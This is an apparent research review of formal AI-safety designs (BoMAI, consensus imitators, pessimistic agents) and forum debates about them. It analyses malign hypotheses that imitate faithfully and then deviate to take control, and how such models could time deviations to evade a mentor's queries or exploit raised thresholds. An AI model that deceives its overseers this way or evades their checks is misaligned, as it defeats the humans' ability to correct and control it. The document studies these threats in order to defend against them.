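Cohen had thought about precomputation but didn't recall noticing how bad the problem was at times before the limit. He paid Christiano a $90 prize for the comment. In this exchange, Cohen estimated a one-in-five chance that simulated beings dominate the prior at some finite time. He kept the estimate that low because he still found it fairly plausible that the prior favours models that follow the same rule throughout.

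### Whether the table survives in later versions

In May 2019, Cohen and colleagues changed the prior so that it counts the Turing machine's internal states. There are about $(c_1S)^{c_2S}$ machines with $S$ states, where the constants depend on the type of machine. The new prior divides each machine's weight by roughly that number, so a table is now penalized for its full size. With $c_1=4$ and $c_2=2$, typical for two-symbol machines, 1.4 trillion bits allow about 20 billion states. That is enough for a table of every possible history up to 33 bits long, or about four typed characters.

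The prior in the published version penalizes memory instead of time. In a February 2020 note in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen calls this prior "totally different, and much better". Christiano's calculation doesn't directly apply to it, so the following analysis is inferred from the definitions, not taken from the thread.

A lookup table saves time by using memory, so a memory penalty normally lowers its weight. On the working tape, a table with one entry for each possible message of 100 letters would need about $10^{141}$ cells. But a table stored in the machine's internal rules takes up no cells, and the original paper doesn't specify how the prior depends on anything except memory. If the rest of the weight depends on program length, such a table can again outweigh the true model. With the settings from the earlier example, the true model is penalized 1,007,000 bits for its 1,000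 cells. A table that avoids this penalty could keep the higher weight for about $BB(10^6)$ episodes.

The 2021 version counts the logarithm of the number of states as memory, which helps a great deal, but maybe not enough. A table of all histories up to $d$ bits long needs about $2^d$ states, so it counts as about $d$ cells. It therefore uses less memory than the true model until the conversation has more bits than the true model has cells. That happens after 125 characters if the true model has 1,000 cells, but only after 125 megabytes of text if it has a billion. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't exclude such a table, because any finite table runs out and so isn't accurate about the infinite future. A prior that also penalizes each state, as the May 2019 version did, would give the table far too little weight to compete with the true model.

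### Simulated beings and shortcuts

A computing penalty could fail against simulated beings even without a lookup table. Wei Dai pointed out that an ordinary computer takes exponentially long to simulate quantum physics exactly. The top-ranked model might therefore be an alien superintelligence that has found faster ways to predict the operator.

Cohen replied by comparing two programs. Program A is the beings' prediction method on its own. Program B simulates the beings, who run the same method until they decide to deviate. B is slower than A, so the penalty should favour A.

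Wei Dai answered that B may be much shorter. A fast method for predicting a human mind could take many bits to write out, while a short program could produce clever beings who have a reason to invent such a method. Similarly, the shortest program that gets a robot from a planet without technology to another star is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, rather than a list of every invention it will need. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1 to make exact physics usable, B's extra slowness hardly matters and the shorter program gets more weight.

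They also disagreed about how slow B would be. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a simulated universe causes an egregious slowdown, and 97% confident that running the method on a virtual machine at least doubles the time. Christiano thought a slightly different program could let the beings write code that the computer runs directly, with no slowdown. Another suggestion was to build only the most important inner loops into the program. Cohen replied that each such addition makes B longer, until it is A plus a malign deviation and therefore longer than A. Even if B is too slow with no additions and too long with all of them, a program in between could still be both short enough and fast enough to win.

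The published memory penalty removes part of this problem. A classical computer can simulate a quantum system with a modest amount of memory if it can take exponentially many steps, so the true model no longer needs the beings' shortcuts. But the published design gives every model unlimited memory between episodes without penalty. The beings could live and plan there, leaving only a short instruction on the working tape for the next episode. This is again an inference from the definitions, but it suggests that the penalty mainly affects models in which reasoning about the outside world happens *during* an episode.

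### The informal case for early safety

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on from demonstrations that opening the door ends the reward. They think this belief is enough to make BoMAI unambitious.

The demonstrations support two different beliefs, though. One is that no further reward is possible once the door opens. The other is that the computer will record zeros for the rest of the episode unless somebody changes them later. If nobody ever changes the zeros, even a thousand demonstrations won't alter the relative odds of the two beliefs. An agent with the second belief would have a reason to open the door if it could persuade the operator to alter the record. Its ignorance of the outside world might prevent this for a while, and a memory penalty might make the second belief unlikely.

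It's also unclear how long BoMAI would be both ignorant and weak. Cohen predicted elsewhere in the thread that it would "far surpass human performance" while its models of people were still rough. If he is right, there will be a period when BoMAI is much more capable than its operators but still has inaccurate models, which weakens his other reassurance that after a certain point BoMAI has to be confused to be dangerous.

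Cohen's most ambitious argument is that the theorem's benefits could arrive long before BoMAI has a perfect model. He defined "$k$-optimal" probabilities as the best approximation to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, that a computer can sample from in $k$ steps. He suggested that these are effectively the true probabilities for an agent that can't compute for longer than that. If the prior contained only models within this limit, the $k$-optimal model could take the true model's place in the proof, and BoMAI would become benign much sooner. Cohen called the argument "shady" and added that if it failed, a safely chosen $\beta$ would make BoMAI useless but not dangerous.

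This substitution is a problem because the proof relies on an advantage that only the true model has. The true model generates the data, so its rivals can't be expected to gain on it, but they may gain on an approximation. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and the agent can run only two models, a benign one that gives heads a 60% chance and a malign one that gives it 40%. They are equally good approximations. Each flip either multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, with equal probability. A random walk like this crosses every threshold infinitely often, so the malign model keeps retaking the lead forever, however far ahead the benign model starts.

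If the benign model were slightly more accurate, the malign one would eventually stop returning, but with such a small difference this could take a very long time. Wei Dai's objection also still applies. Cohen expected a good fast approximation to have a "concise and lovely mathematical description", which would let the approximation beat a program that simulates the people who invented it. Wei Dai doubted that any such approximation exists for quantum physics in general, and expected only a collection of tricks for predicting particular things, such as human minds.

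### Letting the mentor go first

Cohen's idea of letting the mentor control the first $E$ episodes deals with the heavy models, but it doesn't make BoMAI's model accurate about the results of its own plans.

Suppose two models disagree only about a message the mentor would never type. The malign model predicts that the message will earn the maximum reward, and the true model predicts that it will earn nothing. The odds between the two stay the same no matter how many episodes the mentor controls. If the malign model was the most probable at the start, BoMAI sends the message in the first episode it controls, so a longer initial period of mentor control only delays the mistake.

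Cohen and colleagues also consider a less rigid version, in which a high exploration constant $\eta$ keeps the mentor in charge until the memory-cell models have lost. They say the necessary value depends on the true environment, and that they have not been able to narrow it down further. In the two-model example, no value of $\eta$ is high enough. BoMAI calls the mentor only when it expects to learn from the mentor's episode, and here it expects to learn nothing because both models predict the same result for everything the mentor might do.

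A designer could ask the mentor to try unusual messages. That would test more of the models' predictions, but a person might then have to send the dangerous message to find out what it does.

### Choosing β

Wei Dai asked whether any value of $\beta$ makes BoMAI both safe and clever enough to answer a question like how to build a safe, unrestricted general AI. If $\beta$ is too small, the agent ranks only crude models highly and is useless. As $\beta$ increases, the agent becomes more capable and at some point perhaps unsafe, and trial and error is not an acceptable way to find that point.

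Cohen proposed starting with a tiny $\beta$ and raising it. With a tiny $\beta$, the top model outputs random bits for a long time, which is harmless. Wei Dai replied that a designer who doesn't know how wide the safe range is could still overshoot it when raising $\beta$ in steps, and that the range might end before the agent becomes useful.

Wei Dai also noticed that BoMAI moves on to more and more complex models however small $\beta$ is, because the complexity penalty applies once while the evidence for an accurate model accumulates over every episode. This might give malign models more opportunities to rank first. Cohen answered that the theorem's $\beta$ works for all models at once. The earlier bound from Ville's inequality supports Cohen's answer for heavy models, but not for light ones that are wrong about the future.

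For the May 2019 design, Cohen and colleagues sketched a way to calculate $\beta$ without experiments. An operator leaving the room had to take a drug that causes amnesia, with a probability of about one half. A memory-cell model would have to simulate what happens outside before it could determine whether the operator had forgotten the episode, and would waste computation whenever it simulated the wrong outcome. Even if it could reuse 90% of that work, which Cohen and colleagues call a very cautious estimate, it would be slower by at least a fortieth of the computation that the true model does between episodes.

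If the malign model is only a fortieth slower than the true model, a $\beta$ that gives it an extra penalty of $A$ bits gives the true model a penalty of at least $40A$ bits. To outweigh a possible advantage of 1,000 bits in simplicity, the designer has to penalize the true model by at least 40,000 bits relative to a crude model that computes almost nothing. At 6.6 bits per mistake, as in the earlier example, the crude model can make about 6,000 mistakes before the true model catches up.

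Cohen later suggested another method. The designer would start with a safe $\beta$ and collect enough observations to make human-level performance possible. The designer would then exclude all models that use fewer than $s$ steps per episode, and raise $s$ by a small factor each episode until BoMAI performs at a human level. This assumes that a malign model always takes longer than the corresponding benign one by at least some constant factor. Cohen said the method needed more thought. One clear difficulty is that raising $s$ can exclude a benign model before its malign counterpart. For example, if the benign model needs 600 steps and the malign one needs 1,200, a minimum of 1,000 excludes only the benign one. The method then depends on another benign model that uses its 1,000 steps to predict better.

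### One winner or a coalition

Cohen thought that using only the top model offers some protection against simulated beings. He bet that in a Bayes mixture, a team of them with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total credibility could take over the world. When only the top model counts, the models ranked below it have no influence, so malign models can't combine theirs.

Even a coalition with 2% of the credibility could matter. If rewards are between 0 and 1, it can change an action's expected reward by at most 0.02. But BoMAI can choose among an astronomical number of messages, and many may be within 0.02 of the best, so the coalition could decide which of these BoMAI sends. A predictor that instead samples its outputs from the mixture has a 2% chance of following the coalition.

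Christiano didn't see how choosing the top model helps. Many models may be nearly tied, and one will happen to have a slightly shorter program, so he thought choosing the top model is basically the same as picking one at random from the prior. If most of the weight is on malign models, the top model will probably be malign too.

Both arguments have some merit, because the outcome depends on how credibility is distributed among the models. Suppose one benign model has 4% of the credibility and 192 malign models have 0.5% each. The top model is benign, although the mixture is 96% malign. Swapping the labels gives a malign top model in a mixture that is 96% benign. Cohen's argument works only if malign models are numerous but individually weak.

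A coalition can also get around the rule through a single world-model that behaves like a mixture of all the others. A small universal Turing machine does this by reading random bits as a program and running it. Cohen initially hesitated to count machines with few states as simple, because that would favour such models and defeat the purpose of choosing a single one. The May 2019 revision still measured simplicity by the number of states.

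### Malign hypotheses in imitators

Cohen later made a stronger case against the simulated beings, but for systems that predict a person's actions rather than plan to maximize reward. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) argues that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitator should do it well.

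That argument alone doesn't exclude a malign hypothesis, which imitates people perfectly until it deviates. So Cohen and Hutter also answer Christiano directly. In his argument, the beings choose which data to broadcast by sampling from important worlds that they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter reply that whatever distribution the beings use, a simpler hypothesis samples from the same distribution without the beings. Including the beings doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to locate the data either, because they also have to pick the right spot in the right world. And if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lifetime of observations.

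The reply depends on whether "important and exploitable worlds" has a shorter description than the beings who would look for them. It may not, judging by Wei Dai's stranded robot, since an agent with a goal can be shorter to describe than everything it would work out in pursuing that goal. In 2019, Cohen agreed with Wei Dai that once the beings adjust their predictions for which worlds they can take over and which are worth taking over, the resulting distribution might take longer to describe than their whole strategy, including the deviation. Cohen and Hutter now claim that the distribution is much simpler, but they compare the components of each description without estimating their lengths.

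They limit their conclusion to imitators and still consider advanced agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk. Cohen and colleagues showed with their KL budgets that an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a safe imitator is not necessarily safe.

A predictor that uses the whole mixture can still be at risk when the honest hypothesis is simpler. If the two hypotheses fit the data equally well and the honest one is six bits shorter, the beings still have about 1/65 of the credibility, not far below the 1/50 that Cohen thought could be enough to take over the world. A 30-bit difference would reduce their share to about one in a billion.

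## Asking for help when credible models disagree

An imitator can avoid acting on a malign hypothesis by asking the mentor for help when credible models of the mentor disagree. Cohen and colleagues proposed this design, called a consensus imitator, as a remedy for unsafe KL budgets. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee for it that holds from the first step.

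Their setting has few restrictions. The environment never restarts, the mentor may act partly at random, and the mentor's habits may change over time. The imitator starts with a countable set of models of the mentor, and the main assumption is that the true one is among them. From here on, $w$ is the prior weight of the true model of the mentor, not of the world.

### Acting on the lowest probability

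At each step the imitator ranks the models by credibility and keeps a top set. A model is in this set if its credibility is at least $\alpha$ times the combined credibility of itself and every model ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is chosen by the designer. With $\alpha=0.05$ and credibilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the set contains the first three models but not the fourth, because 1% is less than 5% of the combined 100%.

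For each action $a$ after a history $h$, the imitator then finds the lowest probability in the top set:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a\mid h).$$

The imitator takes action $a$ on its own with probability $\pi^i(a\mid h)$. With the remaining probability $\theta(h)$, it queries the mentor, who then chooses the action. The imitator updates its credibilities only on actions that the mentor chose.

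Suppose an imitator runs the chemical plant and has two credible models. One gives a 90% chance that the mentor leaves the valve closed and a 10% chance that the mentor opens it. The other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it leaves the valve closed 60% of the time, opens it 10% of the time, and asks the mentor the remaining 30% of the time.

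Suppose the true mentor would never open the valve, but a malign hypothesis with 16 times the weight of the truth predicts that the mentor will open it at step 10,001. At that step, the lowest probability that any credible model gives each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask for help. The mentor leaves the valve closed, which rules out the malign hypothesis. The reward-maximizing agent in the earlier example could learn the same thing only from the explosion.

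Cohen announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learning process selects a model with goals of its own. A reader asked in the comments how queries could become rare without letting through a malign model that delays its deviation. Cohen answered that queries become infrequent but "well-timed". The imitator has no reason to query while every malign model holds off, and it queries when one deviates because the deviation triggers the query.

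### Protection from the first step

All of this depends on the true model staying in the top set. It can drop out only if its credibility falls below $\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most $\alpha/w$. If $\alpha$ is $w/100$, the true model stays in the set for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least 99%.

As long as it stays there, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. Queries can add to this, because the mentor may choose the same action when asked. If $\pi^d$ is the mentor's true policy, the total probability of an action is at most

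$$\big(1+\theta(h)\big)\,\pi^d(a\mid h).$$

In the first valve example, suppose the 10% model is true. The imitator opens the valve on its own 10% of the time. It asks the mentor another 30% of the time, and the mentor opens the valve in 10% of those cases, which adds 3 percentage points. The total is 13%, or 1.3 times the mentor's 10%.

While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action that the mentor would never take. This is a lifetime guarantee with $\delta=\alpha/w$. It holds even before the imitator has learned anything, and however bad the action's consequences are.

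The inequality also covers mentors who occasionally blunder. If the mentor's chance of taking a catastrophic action is at most $p$ in every situation, the imitator's chance is at most $2p$ per step. If $p$ is one in a billion, the risk over a million steps is at most 0.2%, plus the 1% chance that the true model drops out.

A reader's example in the comments shows what happens when $\alpha$ is too large. There are ten billion equally weighted models, and all the wrong ones imitate the mentor perfectly until the mentor is distracted. They then all predict the same action, which kills the mentor. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the top set holds only 10,000 models. The true one is probably not among them, so the imitator sees no disagreement and kills the mentor. It then queries the dead mentor, observes that nothing happens, and learns to do nothing. Formally, it has converged to the mentor's policy.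 If $\alpha$ is below $10^{-10}$, the set includes all ten billion models, and the imitator asks for help before taking the fatal action.

Cohen and colleagues therefore advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they have no general method for estimating $w$, which the designer doesn't know.

### The bound on queries

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so the paper also limits how often it asks. If $|A|$ is the number of available actions, then

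$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\Big]\le s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum contains cubes because small disagreements take a long time to settle. Suppose the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and a rival model gives one of them a 60% chance. The lowest probabilities that either model gives the two actions are 50% and 40%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. Reducing the rival's credibility relative to the truth by a factor of 1,000 takes about 340 answers on average, or 3,400 steps. If the rival's figure is 51% instead, each answer carries about a hundredth as much information and the imitator asks a tenth as often, so the same reduction takes about 3.5 million steps, a thousand times as many.

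As with the sum of squares for BoMAI's mentor, a finite sum of cubes doesn't mean the queries ever stop. If $\theta$ were $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

The limit $s$ is also very large. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, it grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$ as $w$ shrinks, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness. With two actions, $w=1/1000$ and $\alpha=10^{-5}$, $s$ is about $4.8\times10^{19}$. The bound then allows nearly $4\times10^{20}$ steps on which the imitator asks for help with probability at least 1/2, which at one step per second would take almost 900 times the age of the universe.

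In a toy example, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The employee chooses each feature at random with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 531,441 possible models. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly come from the wrong distribution. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator needed an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. About 12,300 of those steps involve a client, so the employee made roughly 4% of the recommendations. The theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$ if all the models start with equal weight.

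The same $s$ appears in the paper's main theorem, which covers harm that builds up over many steps, such as a client gradually losing patience. Let $p$ be the probability that a bad event would happen within $t$ steps if the mentor always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}.$$

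This theorem also assumes that the environment and the mentor react to an action the same way no matter who chose it. The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but only as the inverse cube of $\log(1/p)$. With the settings above and $t=1000$, a 1% bound requires a $p$ of about $10^{-730{,}000{,}000}$. Multiplying the factors $1+\theta$ over 1,000 steps gives at most $2^{1000}$, so by that calculation a $p$ of $10^{-304}$ is small enough for a 1% bound. In this example the theorem improves on the simpler calculation only for extremely long runs.

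Christiano asked whether the imitator's chance of catastrophe could stay within $1+\varepsilon$ times the mentor's. Cohen thought it could but hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the looseness came from the proof, not the algorithm.

### A case that needs a query for every model

Christiano's hard case, in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, shows that even the best algorithm may have to ask a great many questions. Suppose there are 1,024 decisions and 1,024 equally weighted models of a mentor who never acts at random. At each decision, 1,023 models predict one action and the remaining model, a different one each time, predicts another. The lone model is wrong at every decision except the one where it is the true model, and there the action that all the others predict is catastrophic.

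The learner can't tell this decision from the rest, so it has to ask for help at every decision up to and including this one. Accepting some risk barely helps, since a learner that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe can skip asking at only about 1% of the decisions. A majority vote would make only one mistake here, but it would be catastrophic.

With $N$ equally weighted models, each has weight $w = 1/N$, so the number of queries grows as $1/w$. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person, which would give $1/w$ at least about 30 trillion digits.

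Strictly, 1,023 queries are enough, because each answer eliminates at least one model and the last one left needs no test. This matches an older result in learning theory. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) describes a learner that must either classify each example correctly or abstain. With a finite set $H$ of hypotheses that includes the truth, it needs at most $|H|-1$ abstentions to avoid all mistakes. If it may make $k$ mistakes, about $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions are enough. For a million hypotheses, allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions from a million to about 2,000, and allowing three reduces it to about 130, but these reductions don't help an agent whose first mistake is fatal.

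Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that try to avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. Without further assumptions about the mentor, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than $1/w$ in general, but he found the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. If an agent's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. That observation eliminates the models that predicted wrongly, the next one eliminates many more, and the true model's credibility grows exponentially.

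The paper suggests applying this by letting the mentor act for the first $N$ steps and then using the resulting credibilities as the new prior. This works if many models disagree with the truth early on, but it barely helps if only one model errs at each step, as in Christiano's case. Malign models that wait for a good opportunity could easily behave like that.

### Letting models vote

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Christiano with an algorithm in which the number of requests for help depends mainly on how much weight the malign models have. It assumes that the mentor is deterministic and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The designer has to know an upper limit $m$ on the total prior weight of all malign models and a lower limit $w$ on the prior weight of the true model. The algorithm starts by discarding every model with weight less than $w$.

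At each step, let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0, and $p_1$ the total for those that predict 1. The algorithm chooses 0 if $p_0>p_1+m$ or if no surviving model predicts 1. It chooses 1 if $p_1>p_0+m$ or if no surviving model predicts 0. Otherwise it queries the mentor and discards the models that were wrong.

A margin of more than $m$ means that the malign models can't have decided the vote. Even if all of them predicted 0, removing them would lower $p_0$ by at most $m$, and 0 would still win. Kosoy assumed that a vote among non-malign models is safe, although some of them may be wrong, and said this assumption needed formal justification.

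The number of queries has two parts. Let $S=p_0+p_1$ be the total weight of the surviving models. The algorithm asks only when the two sides are within $m$ of each other, so the losing side has a weight of at least $(S-m)/2$. Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which $S$ exceeds $m$. After about $\log_2(1/m)$ queries, $S$ is at most $2m$. From then on a query may eliminate only one model, but every model has a weight of at least $w$, so at most $2m/w$ further queries are possible. Kosoy's estimate for the total, ignoring constant factors, is

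$$\log\frac1m+\frac mw.$$

| Truth's weight $w$ | Malign weight $m$ | Queries while $S$ is large | Queries after that, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-20}$ | 20 | 2 |
| $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-10}$ | 10 | 2,048 |
| $2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 | 2 |
| $2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-990}$ | 990 | 2,048 |
| $2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-900}$ | 900 | $2.5\times10^{30}$ |

A tiny $w$ is therefore no longer a problem in itself. The ratio $m/w$ matters instead. In the fourth row, about 3,000 queries are enough, even though $1/w$ is around $10^{301}$. In Christiano's hard case, nearly all the weight is on malign models, so $m/w$ is about $N$ and the algorithm asks every time, as it must.

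Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans.

### The ratio of malign to true weight

He wasn't convinced that $m/w$ is small, and thought there was a significant probability that it is $2^{100}$ or more. At a billion queries per second, $2^{100}$ queries would take about 40 trillion years. If models of a person are a trillion bits long, the malign models would have to be only 100 bits shorter than the true one to produce a ratio that large, a difference of one part in ten billion.

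Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a malign one, because a malign model also has to compute when to deviate. Christiano disagreed because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Wei Dai had made much the same argument in the debate about simulated beings. Neither side has a calculation that could settle the disagreement.

Cohen also pointed out that a high ratio needn't mean many queries. One query is enough to eliminate a single malign model, even if it has a thousand times the weight of the truth. A high ratio requires many queries only if the weight is spread over many models that deviate at different times. Christiano answered that we should expect this, because adding bits to a short program produces many variants of it. If one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the truth, around $2^{100}$ variants of it should be no longer than the truth. The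 added bits could, for instance, specify when each variant deviates.

It is less clear whether malign models would deviate at different times. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same moments, because some moments are much better than others for gaining influence. One query at such a moment would eliminate all the models that deviated then. Spreading out their deviations would exhaust the mentor's patience, but only the models that deviated later would benefit. A planner inside a malign model that deviated early would sacrifice its own chance for others whose goals it doesn't share. One reader suggested that some of these planners might have similar enough goals to cooperate anyway.

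Christiano objected that a competent planner deviates only when it has some chance of escaping a query. If the operator is limited to a billion queries and there are two billion malign models, the chance of a query is at most one half at some of the two billion best opportunities to deviate. Cohen replied that the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard. While the true model is in the top set, any deviation triggers a query, so waiting for an unguarded moment doesn't help. Cohen is right about safety, since the theorem doesn't depend on when the models deviate. Christiano's argument applies to an operator with a limited number of queries, who will eventually have to stop asking.

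Christiano also noted that if a theorem relies on most wrong models disappearing quickly, someone should state and prove that step. Cohen agreed, but thought it might be hard to do better than adding the step as an assumption.

Kosoy first argued that a high ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation, and would then have worse problems than AI. She withdrew this argument after Christiano's objections and proposed a prior with a separate, generous allowance for locating the data, so that a malign model would gain little by saving bits there. Christiano thought the universal prior probably has other faults that an attacker could exploit, and was "kind of scared" of having to find them all. Kosoy was more optimistic because she expected most faults to change $m$ and $w$ by similar factors and so barely change the ratio.

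### Mentors who act partly at random

Kosoy thought removing the assumption of a deterministic mentor was mostly a technical matter. Christiano guessed that the number of queries would then grow as $(m/w)^2$, because a malign model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting a plainly wrong action. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum.

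Solomonoff's bound limits a mixture's total error to $\ln(1/w)$, but the predictor can't calculate its error at a given step without knowing the truth. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) construct an estimate that the predictor can calculate and that, with high probability, is never lower than the actual error. The best general bound they prove for the sum of these estimates is proportional to $1/w$, up to logarithmic factors.

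Suppose a learner must either predict to within $\varepsilon$ or say "I don't know". With $K$ equally weighted models and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, it abstains roughly $(K/\varepsilon^2)\ln(K/\delta)$ times. For 1,000 models, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 1% failure probability, that is more than a million times. Solomonoff's bound implies that the mixture's error reaches 0.1 on at most about 345 steps on average, but the learner has to abstain far more often because it can't identify those steps.

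### If the true model is missing, or the mentor is

All these guarantees assume that some model matches the mentor exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic for models a computer can run. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but Zhang and Chaudhuri show that even rare exceptions can cause mistakes. If the truth may differ from the nearest hypothesis on up to $l$ examples, then for some finite sets of hypotheses, every learner that abstains only finitely often can be forced into at least $l$ mistakes. With $l=1$, such a learner can no longer be sure of avoiding a fatal mistake.

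Nobody knows how to approximate the consensus imitator efficiently. In the paper on KL budgets, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward this. They are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. A commenter under the 2021 announcement worried that neural networks trained in similar ways would make the same errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Christiano added that efficient learning methods tend to run one model most of the time, so consulting $m/w$ of them could multiply the computation needed for every decision.

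Asking for help also has to be safe. A car that stops on a motorway to wait for its mentor is in danger, and Christiano worried about many AI systems stopping at the same time. And an imitator can't do much better than its mentor, which is one reason for designs like the one in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), where the agent maximizes reward and defers to a mentor when it expects trouble.

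A malign hypothesis may cause a disaster early in BoMAI's operation. A consensus imitator instead relies on its mentor to do much of the work early on. This is a nuisance if $m/w$ is 1,000, but if it is $2^{100}$ and the malign models deviate one at a time, the imitator may never become useful. People may not be willing to wait, so the delay could become a safety problem again. Cohen remarked that the planners inside malign models could still hope that the operators would quietly raise $\alpha$ after the billionth query. If the operators raise it too far, the true model can drop out of the top set, and the next deviation may not trigger a query.

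## Never being the first to cause an event

A consensus imitator does little that its mentor wouldn't do. An agent that maximizes reward can outperform its mentor, but it can also follow a disastrous plan, either because one of its models is wrong or because the plan does earn reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-maximizing agent that, for any event in a large class, is almost certain never to be the first to cause it. A catastrophe that would end the agent's run hasn't happened yet, so an agent that avoids causing new events in this class also avoids causing the catastrophes among them, even if nobody has listed them in advance.

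### Planning for the worst credible model

The agent ranks its world-models by credibility and keeps them from the top down until the rest have less than a share $\kappa$ of the total credibility. (Cohen and Hutter write this share as $1-\beta$, but their $\beta$ is unrelated to BoMAI's memory penalty.) For each policy, the agent calculates the expected future reward in every model it has kept, with later rewards counting for less. The lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent prefers the policy whose pessimistic value is highest. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the agent more pessimistic because it considers more models.

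In the chemical plant, the malign hypothesis had 94.1% of the credibility and the true model had 5.9%. If $\kappa$ is 5%, the agent can't exclude the true model. If an explosion ends all reward, opening the valve has a pessimistic value of zero, because the true model predicts an explosion. Keeping the valve closed has a pessimistic value of 0.4, so the agent keeps it closed.

In the harder version of the example, which no penalty could fix, the malign hypothesis also predicts an explosion if the valve stays closed. Both actions then have a pessimistic value of zero. The agent asks its mentor whenever every policy has that value, and the mentor leaves the valve closed.

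The agent also asks the mentor to act when the mentor might earn more reward. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, each with probability proportional to its credibility, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent needs these demonstrations because its pessimism discourages it from exploring.

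### A model in which the new event ends all reward

In the valve example, the true model predicted low reward from the disaster, but sometimes the true model predicts high reward from one. For example, an agent that seized the computer recording its reward might really receive the maximum reward forever. The safety theorem covers this case too.

An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action, and $E$ happens when the latest action completes one of these histories. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The theorem states that

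$$P\big[\text{the agent, not the mentor, is the first to cause } E\big]\le\frac{\kappa}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$.

The proof again uses Ville's inequality, which shows that the chance of the true model $\mu$'s credibility ever falling to a fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight is at most $\delta$. Before $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make the same predictions, so the ratio of their credibilities stays fixed. If the credibility of $\mu$ never falls that far, the credibility of $\mu_E$ therefore stays above $\delta\,w(\mu_E)$. If $\delta\,w(\mu_E)$ equals $\kappa$, the agent can never leave $\mu_E$ out, and any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a positive value if there is one, and asks the mentor if there isn't.

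This is a lifetime guarantee with $\delta=\kappa/w(\mu_E)$. The agent also has no reason to cause $E$ as a step towards something else, because in its pessimistic valuation nothing good can follow $E$.

The designer needs a limit on how hard $E$ is to compute, but doesn't have to define $E$. The agent considers every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and these limits must leave enough room to check at every step whether $E$ has happened. In a post about the agent, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of $E$.

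The required pessimism is extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and $E$ adds 50 bits to the program, so that $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-1050}$. For a 1% risk, $\kappa$ has to be about $2^{-1057}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest an initial period of mentor control here too. If this raises the true model's credibility to 50%, a $\kappa$ of about $2^{-58}$ is enough. But training can't remove the factor of $2^{-50}$ that comes from adding $E$, because no observation before $E$ distinguishes $\mu_E$ from $\mu$.

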